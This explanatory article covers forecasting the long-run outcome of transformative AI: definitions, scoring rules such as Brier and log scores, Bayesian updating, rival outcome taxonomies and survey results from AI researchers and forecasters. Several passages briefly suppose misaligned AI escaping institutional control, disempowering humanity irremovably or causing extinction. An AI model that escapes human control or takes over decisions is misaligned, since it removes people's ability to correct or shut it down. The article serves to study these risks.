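# Forecasting whether transformative AI turns out well or badly, and judging new developments as they arrive

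## What does it mean to forecast how transformative AI turns out?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Researchers, economists and professional forecasters disagree widely about whether it would leave humanity much better off, much worse off or extinct. Forecasting how it turns out means assigning probabilities to those outcomes and revising them as events unfold.

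### The term and its size

The definition goes back to *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky wanted a term that identified AI by the size of its effects, whether or not the systems resembled human minds. Because a comparison with the industrial revolution leaves a lot to judgment, he added a more detailed version. AI would very likely qualify if it could do all the work of human scientists in developing some technology that then drives such a transition. It would also qualify if, at roughly the cost of hiring people, it could do the jobs that made up most of the world's full-time employment in 2016, or that earned over half the world's wages. So would surveillance, autonomous weapons or another AI-centred technology that became the main driver of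 such a transition. Karnofsky notes that neither version strictly implies the other.

Muehlhauser reports in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people took the phrase to mean something like the "4th industrial revolution" of business literature, which usually denotes a far smaller change than Open Philanthropy intends. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and they shifted much more after the first industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

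*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) uses the word more broadly. It calls AI "transformative" once its impact matches that of electricity or the internal combustion engine, and reserves "radically transformative" for change on the scale of the industrial revolution. When people ask about humanity's prospects, they are asking about transformative AI in Karnofsky's larger sense.

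The long-run outcome is how things stand for humanity decades or more after transformative AI arrives. The early years can be a poor guide to it. Britain's industrial revolution took about a century, and *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) notes that in such transitions people often lose their livelihoods before the benefits spread. Some changes also last. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call a change practically irreversible if no group could undo it even with the will, the knowledge and the resources. Nuclear weapons changed how great powers weigh going to war with each other in this way. The strongest case is lock-in, a state in which some feature of the world, such as who rules, can no longer change for a very long time. Muehlhauser allows that AI's effects could be more or less locked in before they are fully visible.

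### Arrival, capability and outcome

People often treat three questions as one: when transformative AI will arrive, what it will be able to do, and whether the result will be good for humanity.

Much of the quantitative work is about when transformative AI will arrive. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky introduces a set of posts summarising hundreds of pages of reports, almost all of them about the year of arrival. He estimates a better than 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. If such AI arrives, he sees at least a 50% chance that humans as we know them soon stop being the main force in world events, replaced by digital people (minds that run on computers), misaligned AI (systems whose goals conflict with ours) or something else. Even this estimate does not separate good outcomes from bad ones, because it covers both a world of flourishing digital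 people and a world under misaligned AI.

The term transformative AI refers to effects, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence describe abilities. *Transformative AI*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, makes this distinction explicit. AGI usually means a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can, and superintelligence means one that far exceeds humans in nearly all of them. An AGI could exist without transforming the world, and a system that greatly sped up science could transform it while lacking many ordinary human skills.

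The same abilities could lead to very different results. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews economic models that include work by Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise, stagnate or collapse during a transition to AGI. It also covers Jones's model of the tradeoff between AI-driven growth and existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Models like these show that several outcomes are possible under different assumptions, but not which assumptions hold. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that governments could use AI decision-making systems for central economic planning, with results that might be very positive or very negative. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* goes further and claims that outcomes depend less on technological capability than on the institutions governing its use. It doesn't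 test this claim, which would fit badly with a future in which AI systems escape the control of any institution.

Arrival dates bear on the outcome because a fast transition leaves less time to prepare. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone worry that firms may be unable to find new uses for displaced labour, though they did so in earlier waves of automation. So a date can inform a forecast of how things will go but can't replace it.

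### Probability forecasts and resolution

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0% and 100% to a stated event. One dry day does not refute a forecast of a 70% chance of rain, but a long run of such forecasts counts against the forecaster if rain fell on only four days in ten. Statisticians call the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies calibration. Anyone can achieve calibration by quoting the local average chance of rain every day, so Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe the forecaster's goal as being as specific, or "sharp", as calibration permits.

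All of this depends on resolution, which is both the act of declaring a question answered and the rule for doing so. On Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, question writers set the criteria beforehand, and only the platform's administrators can apply them. In its guidance, Metaculus compares the criteria to a legal contract. It gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question and prefers to ask what score the country will receive in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. Administrators resolve a question as Ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, and annul it if events overturn one of its assumptions. Forecasters receive no score in either case.

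"Will transformative AI be good for humanity?" looks a lot like the question about collapse. It is also conditional, since it has no answer unless such AI arrives. Metaculus handles conditional questions by asking for two probabilities, one if a prior event happens and one if it doesn't, and annuls the one whose condition isn't met. Someone who gives an 80% chance of a good outcome if transformative AI arrives by 2100 would get no score for that forecast if no such AI arrives by then.

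### How scores reward accuracy

Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters had an old complaint: the systems used to grade them encouraged them to play the system instead of saying what they expected. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that removes the temptation. In the form now usual for yes-or-no events it is

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

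where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier added up the squared errors for both "rain" and "no rain", so his own scale runs from 0 to 2.)

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that happened. A perfect score is again zero, and worse forecasts score further below zero.

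Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain tomorrow is 70%. She can report 70%, hedge with 50%, or exaggerate with 90%. The expected scores in the table are based on her belief of 70%, whichever figure she reports.

| Reported chance of rain | Brier if rain | Brier if dry | Expected Brier | Log if rain | Log if dry | Expected log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
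| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |

She gets the best expected score on both measures by reporting the probability she actually believes. Exaggerating to 90% hurts her expected Brier score exactly as much as claiming to know nothing would, and it hurts her expected log score more.

Suppose *S*(*P*, *Q*) is the reward a forecaster expects if she reports *P* while believing *Q*, with higher rewards better. Gneiting and Raftery call a scoring rule strictly proper if *S*(*Q*, *Q*) ≥ *S*(*P*, *Q*) for every *P* and *Q*, with equality only when *P* = *Q*. Many natural-looking rules are not strictly proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* considers a rule whose score is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual result. Under this rule, a forecaster who believes a fair die has a 17% chance of rolling a six would average 0.72 by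 reporting 17%, but 0.80 by reporting 5%.

The Brier and log scores treat probabilities near 0% or 100% very differently. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are nearly identical (0.980 and 0.998), but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. A forecast of 0% for something that then happens gets a log score of minus infinity. The choice of rule therefore matters when people disagree about small probabilities of catastrophe.

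Forecasts about transformative AI are hard to score for two other reasons. First, a score means little without a baseline. Brier gave the example of ten rain forecasts that scored 0.19 on his scale. This was respectable because forecasting 30% every time, the actual frequency of rain in those ten cases, would have scored a worse 0.42. No comparable frequency exists for transformative AI, because it has never happened. Second, a single score is very weak evidence of skill. If the true chance of each event is 70%, a forecaster who always says 70% beats one who always says 60% by an average of only 0.01 Brier points per question. It takes roughly 340 independent questions for that gap to reach twice its standard error, and the long-run outcome of transformative AI is only one question.

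### Why a forecast for 2100 teaches its author nothing

Weather forecasters improve because they find out the next day how they did. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call rapid accuracy feedback a prerequisite for learning, and observe that rigorous answers to the questions policymakers care about most may take decades. Someone who in 2026 puts a 5% chance on catastrophe by 2100 may have to wait 74 years to learn whether 1% or 30% would have scored better.

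Even unusually long studies cover only part of that span. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored geopolitical judgments made in 1988 and 1997 over periods of 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of those periods ended in 2022. The longest, 25 years, is about a third of the time from 2026 to 2100.

Extinction also makes scoring lopsided. If it happens, nobody will be left to resolve the question, so a forecaster who gave it a high probability can lose points for being wrong but can never gain any for being right.

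Questions that resolve quickly give forecasters feedback sooner, but their connection to the long-run risk is debatable, which Karger and colleagues describe as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. A good record on next year's AI benchmarks is some evidence of judgment, but it is unclear how much of it carries over to forecasting the fate of humanity. A probability for 2100 can't earn a forecaster a track record in time to help, but it is still useful because it makes a disagreement precise and has to be consistent with the forecaster's other probabilities.

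### Updating on evidence

A forecaster who can't learn from the answer can still learn from what happens along the way. The standard tool is Bayes' rule, which in its odds form reads

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds compare two rival hypotheses before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds compare them afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. In symbols, for hypotheses *A* and *B* and evidence *E*:

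P(*A* | *E*) / P(*B* | *E*) = [P(*A*) / P(*B*)] × [P(*E* | *A*) / P(*E* | *B*)]

where P(*A* | *E*) means the probability of *A* given *E*.

Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that it rained overnight, which is odds of 1 to 4. You then look outside and see that the pavement is wet. A wet pavement is 90% likely after rain and 10% likely after a dry night, because a street-cleaning truck sometimes comes by. The likelihood ratio is therefore 90/10, or 9. Multiplying the original odds by 9 gives odds of 9 to 4 in favour of rain, a probability of about 69%. If the truck came every night, the pavement would be wet whatever the weather. The ratio would be about 1, and seeing a wet pavement should leave your estimate at about 20%.

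The same arithmetic applies to Karnofsky's arrival dates. One report he cites deliberately leaves out the details of AI research and uses little more than how long people have been trying, how much effort they have put in and the fact that they haven't yet succeeded. Its best guess is a 20% chance of AGI by 2100, or odds of 1 to 4. Karnofsky's own estimate is two thirds, or odds of 2 to 1. The two figures refer only approximately to the same event. If the events were identical, everything else he knows about AI would need a combined likelihood ratio of about 8 to get from the first figure to the second.

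The starting frequency and the likelihood ratio are both harder to estimate for the outcome of transformative AI. The agricultural and industrial revolutions are the only transitions of comparable size, and two cases are hardly enough to set a starting frequency. The likelihood ratio requires someone to estimate how probable a piece of news would be in a world headed for a good outcome and in a world headed for a bad one. If a leading laboratory delays a model over safety concerns, one observer may see evidence of careful developers and another may see evidence of dangerous systems. Without estimates for both worlds, neither can say which way the delay should move a forecast.

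That leaves two problems. The first is how far anyone can predict the long-run outcome of transformative AI, given that it is a single case with no baseline and forecasters get no feedback within their working lives. The second is how to tell which outcome a new development points to, and how strongly, while there is still time to act. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone raise the possibility that a radical transformation could come without smaller ones before it to serve as warning signs, which would make the second problem much worse.

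## Into what categories can the outcomes be sorted?

There is no agreed list of outcome categories for transformative AI. A rain forecast needs only two, rain and no rain, and anyone can easily tell which occurred. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several lists for transformative AI, but these differ so much that the same future can count as a catastrophe on one and close to utopia on another.

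### What a usable list needs

Possible futures can be sorted into a fixed set of outcome categories. For forecasting, the categories should cover every possible future, so that their probabilities add up to 100%. They shouldn't overlap, or one future could prove two rival forecasts right. People alive at the time should be able to observe which category they are in. Each category should have a date, since "humanity is flourishing" could be false in 2080 and true in 2200.

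The last requirement is that the classes don't hide a value judgement. Two people who expect exactly the same events will give very different probabilities for "a good outcome" if one would call those events good and the other bad.

An imaginary case helps compare the lists. In 2080 people are safe, rich and healthy, but AI systems make every important decision and nobody can remove them. Humanity might have reached this point without a takeover, by handing over one decision after another, a process some researchers call gradual disempowerment.

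### Bostrom's classes of catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the concept of existential risk, asks whether humanity has permanently lost its potential for "desirable future development" (quoted in Cotton-Barratt and Ord, *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, 2015). In a 2013 paper, he divides existential catastrophes into four classes, defined in terms of technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation has nearly as much productive power and control over nature as it could ever achieve.

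- Human extinction: humanity dies out before reaching maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity, for example because civilisation collapses and doesn't recover.
- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity in a dismal form that nobody can repair. A wealthy machine civilisation in which nothing is conscious would qualify.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later destroys them for good.

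These classes cover only disasters and leave all other futures, from drab to glorious, in one unnamed group. The classes are fairly distinct, though a stagnant civilisation will also die out eventually. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a totalitarian regime that controls the whole Earth for thousands of years, until a supervolcano stops agriculture and kills everyone. The regime had already done most of the damage before the extinction.

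Permanence is the bigger difficulty because nobody can observe it. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers someone speaking shortly after an AI-assisted totalitarian takeover that looks permanent. That person could be almost sure it was an existential catastrophe, but never certain, because the regime might still fall. Bostrom's scheme also has no dates, and whoever applies it must decide what counts as "desirable".

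### Existential hope

Cotton-Barratt and Ord add a second regime, from which humanity has a slight chance of escape. It is unclear whether this counts as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. If humanity escapes, the loss wasn't permanent, yet such a regime is what people worried about existential risk want to avoid.

"Existential Risk and Existential Hope: Definitions" defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Conversely, an existential *eucatastrophe* is an event after which the world has much more expected value than before, and existential hope is the chance of one. The paper gives the origin of life as a past example, and Greaves lists "friendly" advanced AI as a possible future one.

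This removes the need to know whether a loss is permanent, but it sorts events rather than final outcomes. Entering the regime is one catastrophe, and losing the last hope of escape is another. If people escape instead, the escape is a eucatastrophe. A forecaster can't tell from a list of such events how things will stand in 2100.

The definition also depends on which kind of probability is used to calculate expected value. Greaves describes a secret lock-in, in which a dictatorship has AI technology that makes its rule permanent and nobody else knows. If the probabilities are objective, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord intend, the catastrophe happens when the regime begins. If they track the available evidence, it seems to happen when people find out. Greaves tentatively prefers a refined version of the definition based on evidence, partly because it is hard to say which level of description (physics,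 biology, politics) would supply the objective chances.

### Five worlds and the questions behind them

*Five Worlds of AI*, a 2023 blog post by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, sorts futures by what AI turns out to be able to do and what happens to people as a result. The first question is whether AI fizzles. If it doesn't, the second is whether civilisation recognisably continues, and the third is whether the result, in either case, is good or bad.

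| World | Does AI fizzle? | Does civilisation recognisably continue? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | Yes | Not asked | AI disappoints, much as nuclear power did, and has limited effects for good or ill |
| Futurama | No | Yes | AI remains a tool, and its benefits clearly outweigh its harms |
| AI-Dystopia | No | Yes | Similar technology brings mass surveillance, job losses and a tiny rich elite |
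| Singularia | No | No | AI systems improve themselves and treat people as benevolent gods would |
| Paperclipalypse | No | No | AI systems improve themselves and humanity dies out |

One of Aaronson and Barak's readers observed that people in one camp of the AI debate worry about Futurama turning into AI-Dystopia, while those in another worry about getting Paperclipalypse instead of Singularia. The two camps assume different answers to the second question, a difference that a plain scale from good to bad would not show.

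If a forecast assumes that transformative AI will be built, it can mostly leave out the first world, which LessWrong's *AI-Fizzle* defines as the futures in which nobody ever creates such AI. But Futurama includes revolutions on the scale of the computer revolution, which might be too small to count as transformative under Karnofsky's comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

The five worlds are extremes and don't cover every case. Aaronson and Barak allow for mixtures and for shifts from one world to another over time. On the discussion page *Five Worlds of AI by Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak*, a critic objects that each label describes one typical world, and that these typical worlds are far apart. Most of the difficult cases fall between them.

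The post doesn't give dates either, so people who wanted to bet on the worlds had to add some. Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) is due to resolve in 2050. The play-money market Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* runs until 2150 because its creator thought 2050 might be too early to know. Another market, *Which AI future will we get?*, resolves to the closest option if none of the five applies, so one person has to judge the hard cases.

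The post openly treats the final question, whether the outcome is good or bad, as a value judgement and gives no rule for answering it. Aaronson and Barak say that the same future could be Futurama to some people and AI-Dystopia to others. When the physicist John Preskill asked in the comments where a world of cyborgs would fit, Aaronson replied that it was probably part of Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether you think being a cyborg would be heaven, hell or neither.

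### Surviving and flourishing

In 2025, the research organisation Forethought published a series of essays about the futures that fall outside Bostrom's named categories. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) separates the question of whether humanity gets through this century without a near-total loss of value from the question of how good the future is, if it does, compared with the best it could realistically have had.

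MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse value futures on a scale where extinction is 0 and a "best feasible" future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, is 1. A future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a coin flip between the two. They call a future worth more than 0.5 "mostly great", and one worth more than 0.9 "near-best", or a eutopia.

A wonderful world can score badly by this standard. In the essays' "common-sense utopia", a hundred billion people at a time live happily and freely, war has ended and nature has recovered. It might still score far below 0.5 if its inhabitants mistreat digital minds, misunderstand what makes a life go well, or never settle the galaxy when a larger civilisation would have been far better. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't claim to know which of these would be mistakes. They argue that, on many moral views, a world needs more than comfort and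 freedom to score well, and that these views differ on what else it needs.

These thresholds have several problems as forecasting classes. They are nested, since every near-best future is also mostly great, and futures below 0.5 have no common name although they range from pleasant to worse than extinction. Flourishing has no date attached, even a rough one like the "this century" used for survival. The inhabitants of a poor future might also be content and never notice what they had missed. And since the top of the scale is a percentile, it depends on a forecast. A forecaster who learns that the best futures are better than she thought has to lower the scores of all the others, even though nothing about them has changed.

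MacAskill and Moorhouse are at least open about the value judgement in their essays. The scale works only for moral views on which every pair of futures can be ranked and the differences expressed in numbers, and they acknowledge that some reasonable views don't allow this.

### Where the 2080 world goes

Under Bostrom's scheme, the 2080 world is a flawed realisation if technology has matured and you think that a species unable to govern itself has lost most of its potential. If the AI systems go on to help people build something splendid, it may not be a catastrophe. If they halt technological progress for good, it is permanent stagnation. An observer in 2080 could not tell which of these is right, because the class depends on what happens in later centuries.

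For Cotton-Barratt and Ord, whether the arrival of AI rule is a catastrophe or a eucatastrophe depends on what people could have expected before. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a flourishing, self-governing future is worth 1, extinction is worth 0, and the 2080 world under AI rule is worth 0.4. If people previously faced a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of flourishing, the expected value was 0.1, so AI rule quadruples it and is a eucatastrophe. If the chances were reversed, AI rule lowers the expected value from 0.9 to 0.4 and is a catastrophe, even though the people of 2080 live identical lives in both cases.

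Of the five worlds, Singularia is the closest to the one in 2080. Futurama doesn't fit, because people there still use AI as a tool. A critic could argue for AI-Dystopia, because people there can no longer refuse or subvert orders, which Aaronson and Barak list as one of its harms. But AI-Dystopia has technology like Futurama's, along with poverty and a tiny elite, neither of which exists in 2080. So Aaronson and Barak's scheme puts the 2080 world in the class they call an "AI utopia", though Bostrom's might class it as an existential catastrophe.

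The Forethought essays allow the widest range of answers. MacAskill counts "permanent disempowerment" as a failure to survive, which would put the 2080 world near 0, alongside extinction. But in the series' launch post, *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, he mentions only disempowerment by "valueless AIs". According to a note in the essays, society could even reach a near-best future under AI systems that had found the right moral view and acted on it. The 2080 world could therefore score anywhere from about 0 to above 0.9, depending on the values of the systems in charge.

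The schemes compare the world of 2080 with different things: humanity's full potential, what people could expect the day before, a short list of imagined worlds, and the best feasible future. They also differ on whether self-government matters in itself or only because it protects people's welfare. More evidence about AI wouldn't settle either disagreement, because neither is about the facts of 2080.

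### Why "mixed" is the hardest class

Another reader told Aaronson and Barak that their list lacked a world that changes fast in a complex mixture of good and bad ways, so that whether it is good overall is a matter of opinion. This is a mixed outcome, with large, lasting gains and losses.

People still can't agree whether the industrial revolution, the last transition of comparable size, made the world better overall, even though historians have far more evidence about it than anyone has about 2080. Incomes have risen enormously since industrialisation began, and billions of people have escaped poverty. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think the misery of tens of billions of farmed animals every year may outweigh most or all of these gains.

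The gains and losses often fall on different groups, so an outcome's category can depend on how much weight suffering gets relative to happiness. Suppose 90% of people each gain 10 units of well-being and the other 10% each suffer a loss of 20. Averaged over everyone, that is a gain of 9 and a loss of 2, so the outcome looks good if both count equally. But many people think suffering should count for more, and MacAskill roughly estimates that it should get 4 to 10 times the weight of happiness. At 4 times, the weighted loss is 8 and the outcome is still just about good, but at 10 times the loss is 20 and the outcome is clearly bad.

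Averages also hide losses to particular groups. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticises Bostrom for leaving genocide out of his philosophy. Perpetrators of genocide try to permanently remove some ways of being human from the Earth, which fits his definition of existential risk even when most of humanity survives. If AI made the majority rich but helped a government erase a minority culture, the outcome might still count as good when measured by total welfare.

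Time creates the same difficulty. If people gain one unit a year for 150 years and then lose one unit a year for the next 1,500, the losses are ten times the gains when every year counts equally. But the gains are about twenty times the losses when each year counts 2% less than the one before.

Adding up gains and losses assumes that a gain can make up for a loss. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that value may work more like multiplication, so that one very low factor ruins the whole. In their example, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.02. If the 0.03 stood for self-government and the other scores for things like health and safety, the example would describe the 2080 world fairly well. That world would count as good if the scores were averaged, but as nearly worthless if they were multiplied.

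A large survey of AI researchers uses a five-step scale from extremely good to extremely bad, which leaves each respondent to weigh the different parts of an outcome privately. Forecasters do better to ask about the parts separately, such as whether at least a billion humans are alive in 2080, whether any human institution can shut down the most powerful AI systems, and what share of people live in poverty. These questions have dates and mostly observable answers, so two people with opposed values can agree on what happened. Some government scenarios already describe futures feature by feature.

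The approach has drawbacks. Three yes-or-no questions already produce eight combinations, and someone has to choose the questions. Greaves points out that replacing evaluative words with descriptive ones relies on the author's own beliefs about which cases matter, so a person with other beliefs may find that the new definition misses the point. Choosing the questions still involves a value judgement, but others can now see it and object to it.

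### Is survival good by definition?

Many discussions of AI risk treat human survival as the good outcome and extinction as the bad one. This division is practical partly because extinction is easy to understand, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend talking about extinction risk wherever that simpler term will do. Extinction also rules out every other future, whereas people who survive a bad period may be able to correct it. On a "total" view of ethics, which adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, early extinction would be an enormous loss if future lives are good on average. Rising life expectancy and falling child mortality give some reason to expect they will be.

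Humanity could survive and still have a terrible future, such as a permanent dictatorship or suffering on an astronomical scale. Some ethical views also deny that early extinction would be enormously bad. Greaves mentions views that give strong priority to preventing suffering, and the argument that humans harm other animals so much that the world would be better without humans. It is also unclear what "person-affecting" views, which roughly judge outcomes by how they affect particular people, imply about extinction. Greaves defines existential catastrophe as any event about as bad as premature extinction, but notes that such events are very bad only if premature extinction is very bad.

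In *Axiological Cluelessness*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Kruus (2025) considers it plausible that we are entirely ignorant of whether the distant future will be good or bad on balance. If so, some global health charities would do more good per dollar than preventing extinction. Well-known estimates of the value of preventing extinction assume that people will have good lives on average for between 100 million and 10 billion years, while population and climate projections rarely extend beyond about 130 years. That gap is a good reason for caution, but complete ignorance is a much stronger claim. Most beings try to make their own lives go better, which is at least weak evidence that good futures are more likely than bad ones.

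The categories also depend on who has to survive. The forum post *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord's explanation that his focus on humanity isn't meant to exclude the value of other animals or the environment. Greaves argues that it need not be a catastrophe if other intelligent and sentient beings, perhaps artificial ones, replace *Homo sapiens*. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise count an outcome as extinction only if no "morally valuable successor" takes humanity's place. The successor test may be the right one ethically, but it is a poor rule for settling a forecast because people would have to know whether the successors were conscious. It is much easier to check whether any humans are alive.

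Forecasts work best when they treat extinction as its own descriptive category, without assuming that every other outcome is good. In MacAskill's illustrative example, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the century and, if it survives, gets a future worth 10% of the best feasible one. Eliminating the risk to survival would add 2% of the best feasible value (20% of 10%), while making the surviving futures as good as possible would add 72%. A forecaster who reported only "an 80% chance of a good outcome" would leave out this much larger potential gain.

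## What outcomes do experts and forecasters expect?

More AI researchers expect a good long-run outcome than a bad one, but the typical researcher puts the chance of human extinction or something comparably bad at about one in ten. Forecasters and prediction-market traders also tend to expect good outcomes, though the probabilities they give any particular outcome can differ severalfold.

### The AI Impacts surveys

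Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. It asks them to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people) will exist at some point, and to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), a betting page about the survey, reproduces the wording. The medians in the table come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covers the first survey, with 352 respondents.

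| Long-run effect on humanity | Median probability, 2016 |
|---|---|
| Extremely good (such as rapid growth in human flourishing) | 20% |
| On balance good | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% |
| Extremely bad (such as human extinction) | 5% |

These medians add up to only 80% because the median for each outcome can come from a different person. The median for the worst outcome was again 5% in 2022 and 2023.

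Many researchers take both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes seriously. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

AI Impacts also asks directly for the chance that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer in 2023 was 5%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines that followed, which all reported some version of a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. However, the question also covers a future in which everyone lives but nobody has any power.

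The latest edition, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and about 10% of the recipients replied, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026). The median answer to the direct question was 10%, twice the 2023 figure.

That doubling exaggerates the change, since the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few respondents change their minds. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, so the median only just reached that level. In 2023, between 38% and 51% had given at least 10%, depending on the version.

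The low response rate could bias the results if worried researchers were more or less likely than others to reply. Portfolio adds that the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the conferences and journals that AI Impacts draws on. The answers are from 2024, so they can't reflect anything that happened in 2025 or 2026.

A newer but much smaller survey found less optimism. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Of these, 48.5% expected a fairly good or very good long-run effect on humanity, 19.4% a somewhat negative one and 9.7% an extremely negative one. The 9.7% is the share of respondents who chose that answer, so it isn't comparable with a 10% median probability of disaster.

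### LEAP on the overall impact of AI

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has collected forecasts in regular waves since the summer of 2025, and now does so monthly. Its experts are AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. Members of the public answer the same questions, as do superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts in tournaments. Participants also explain their reasoning in writing.

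The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave of the institute's panel, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. In that wave, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public predicted that AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years would be somewhat or very positive. These figures are again shares of people, so an expert who thinks a positive impact is 55% likely and one who thinks it is 99% likely could both be among the 57.5%.

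Answers varied by area of life. About 73% of experts thought AI would make people better at solving problems, but 68% thought it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. Two thirds of the public and half of the superforecasters agreed about relationships.

In the same wave, the institute repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how large AI's impact will be by 2040. The question uses the Technological Richter Scale, a ranking devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Agriculture is at level 9 and the rise of humans is at level 10.

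| Average expected level for AI in 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

This comparison includes only the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, so the rise isn't due to new people joining. The rise is also modest, since about 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. But the share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level grew from 38% to 53%.

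Because agriculture is the benchmark for level 9, the top two levels correspond roughly to transformative AI. Experts now give a 35% chance that AI will reach one of these levels by 2040. The scale measures only the size of AI's impact, though, and an impact comparable to the rise of humans could be extremely good or extremely bad for people.

### LEAP on harms and benefits

The next two waves covered harms and benefits separately. For many questions, participants gave one forecast assuming that AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and remains a capable assistant, and another assuming that it progresses rapidly and rivals the best humans at mental and physical work. The table combines results from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

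| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| The same, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

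Experts expect rapid AI progress to make a global catastrophe about five times as likely over the longer periods, and to add a decade to American lives. In their written comments, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because society has less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

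Most experts and superforecasters do expect smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The public's figure was only 35%, even though the public was less hopeful than the experts about AI's overall impact. The forecasters thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

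AI could also cause political harm that wouldn't show up in a count of deaths. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040.

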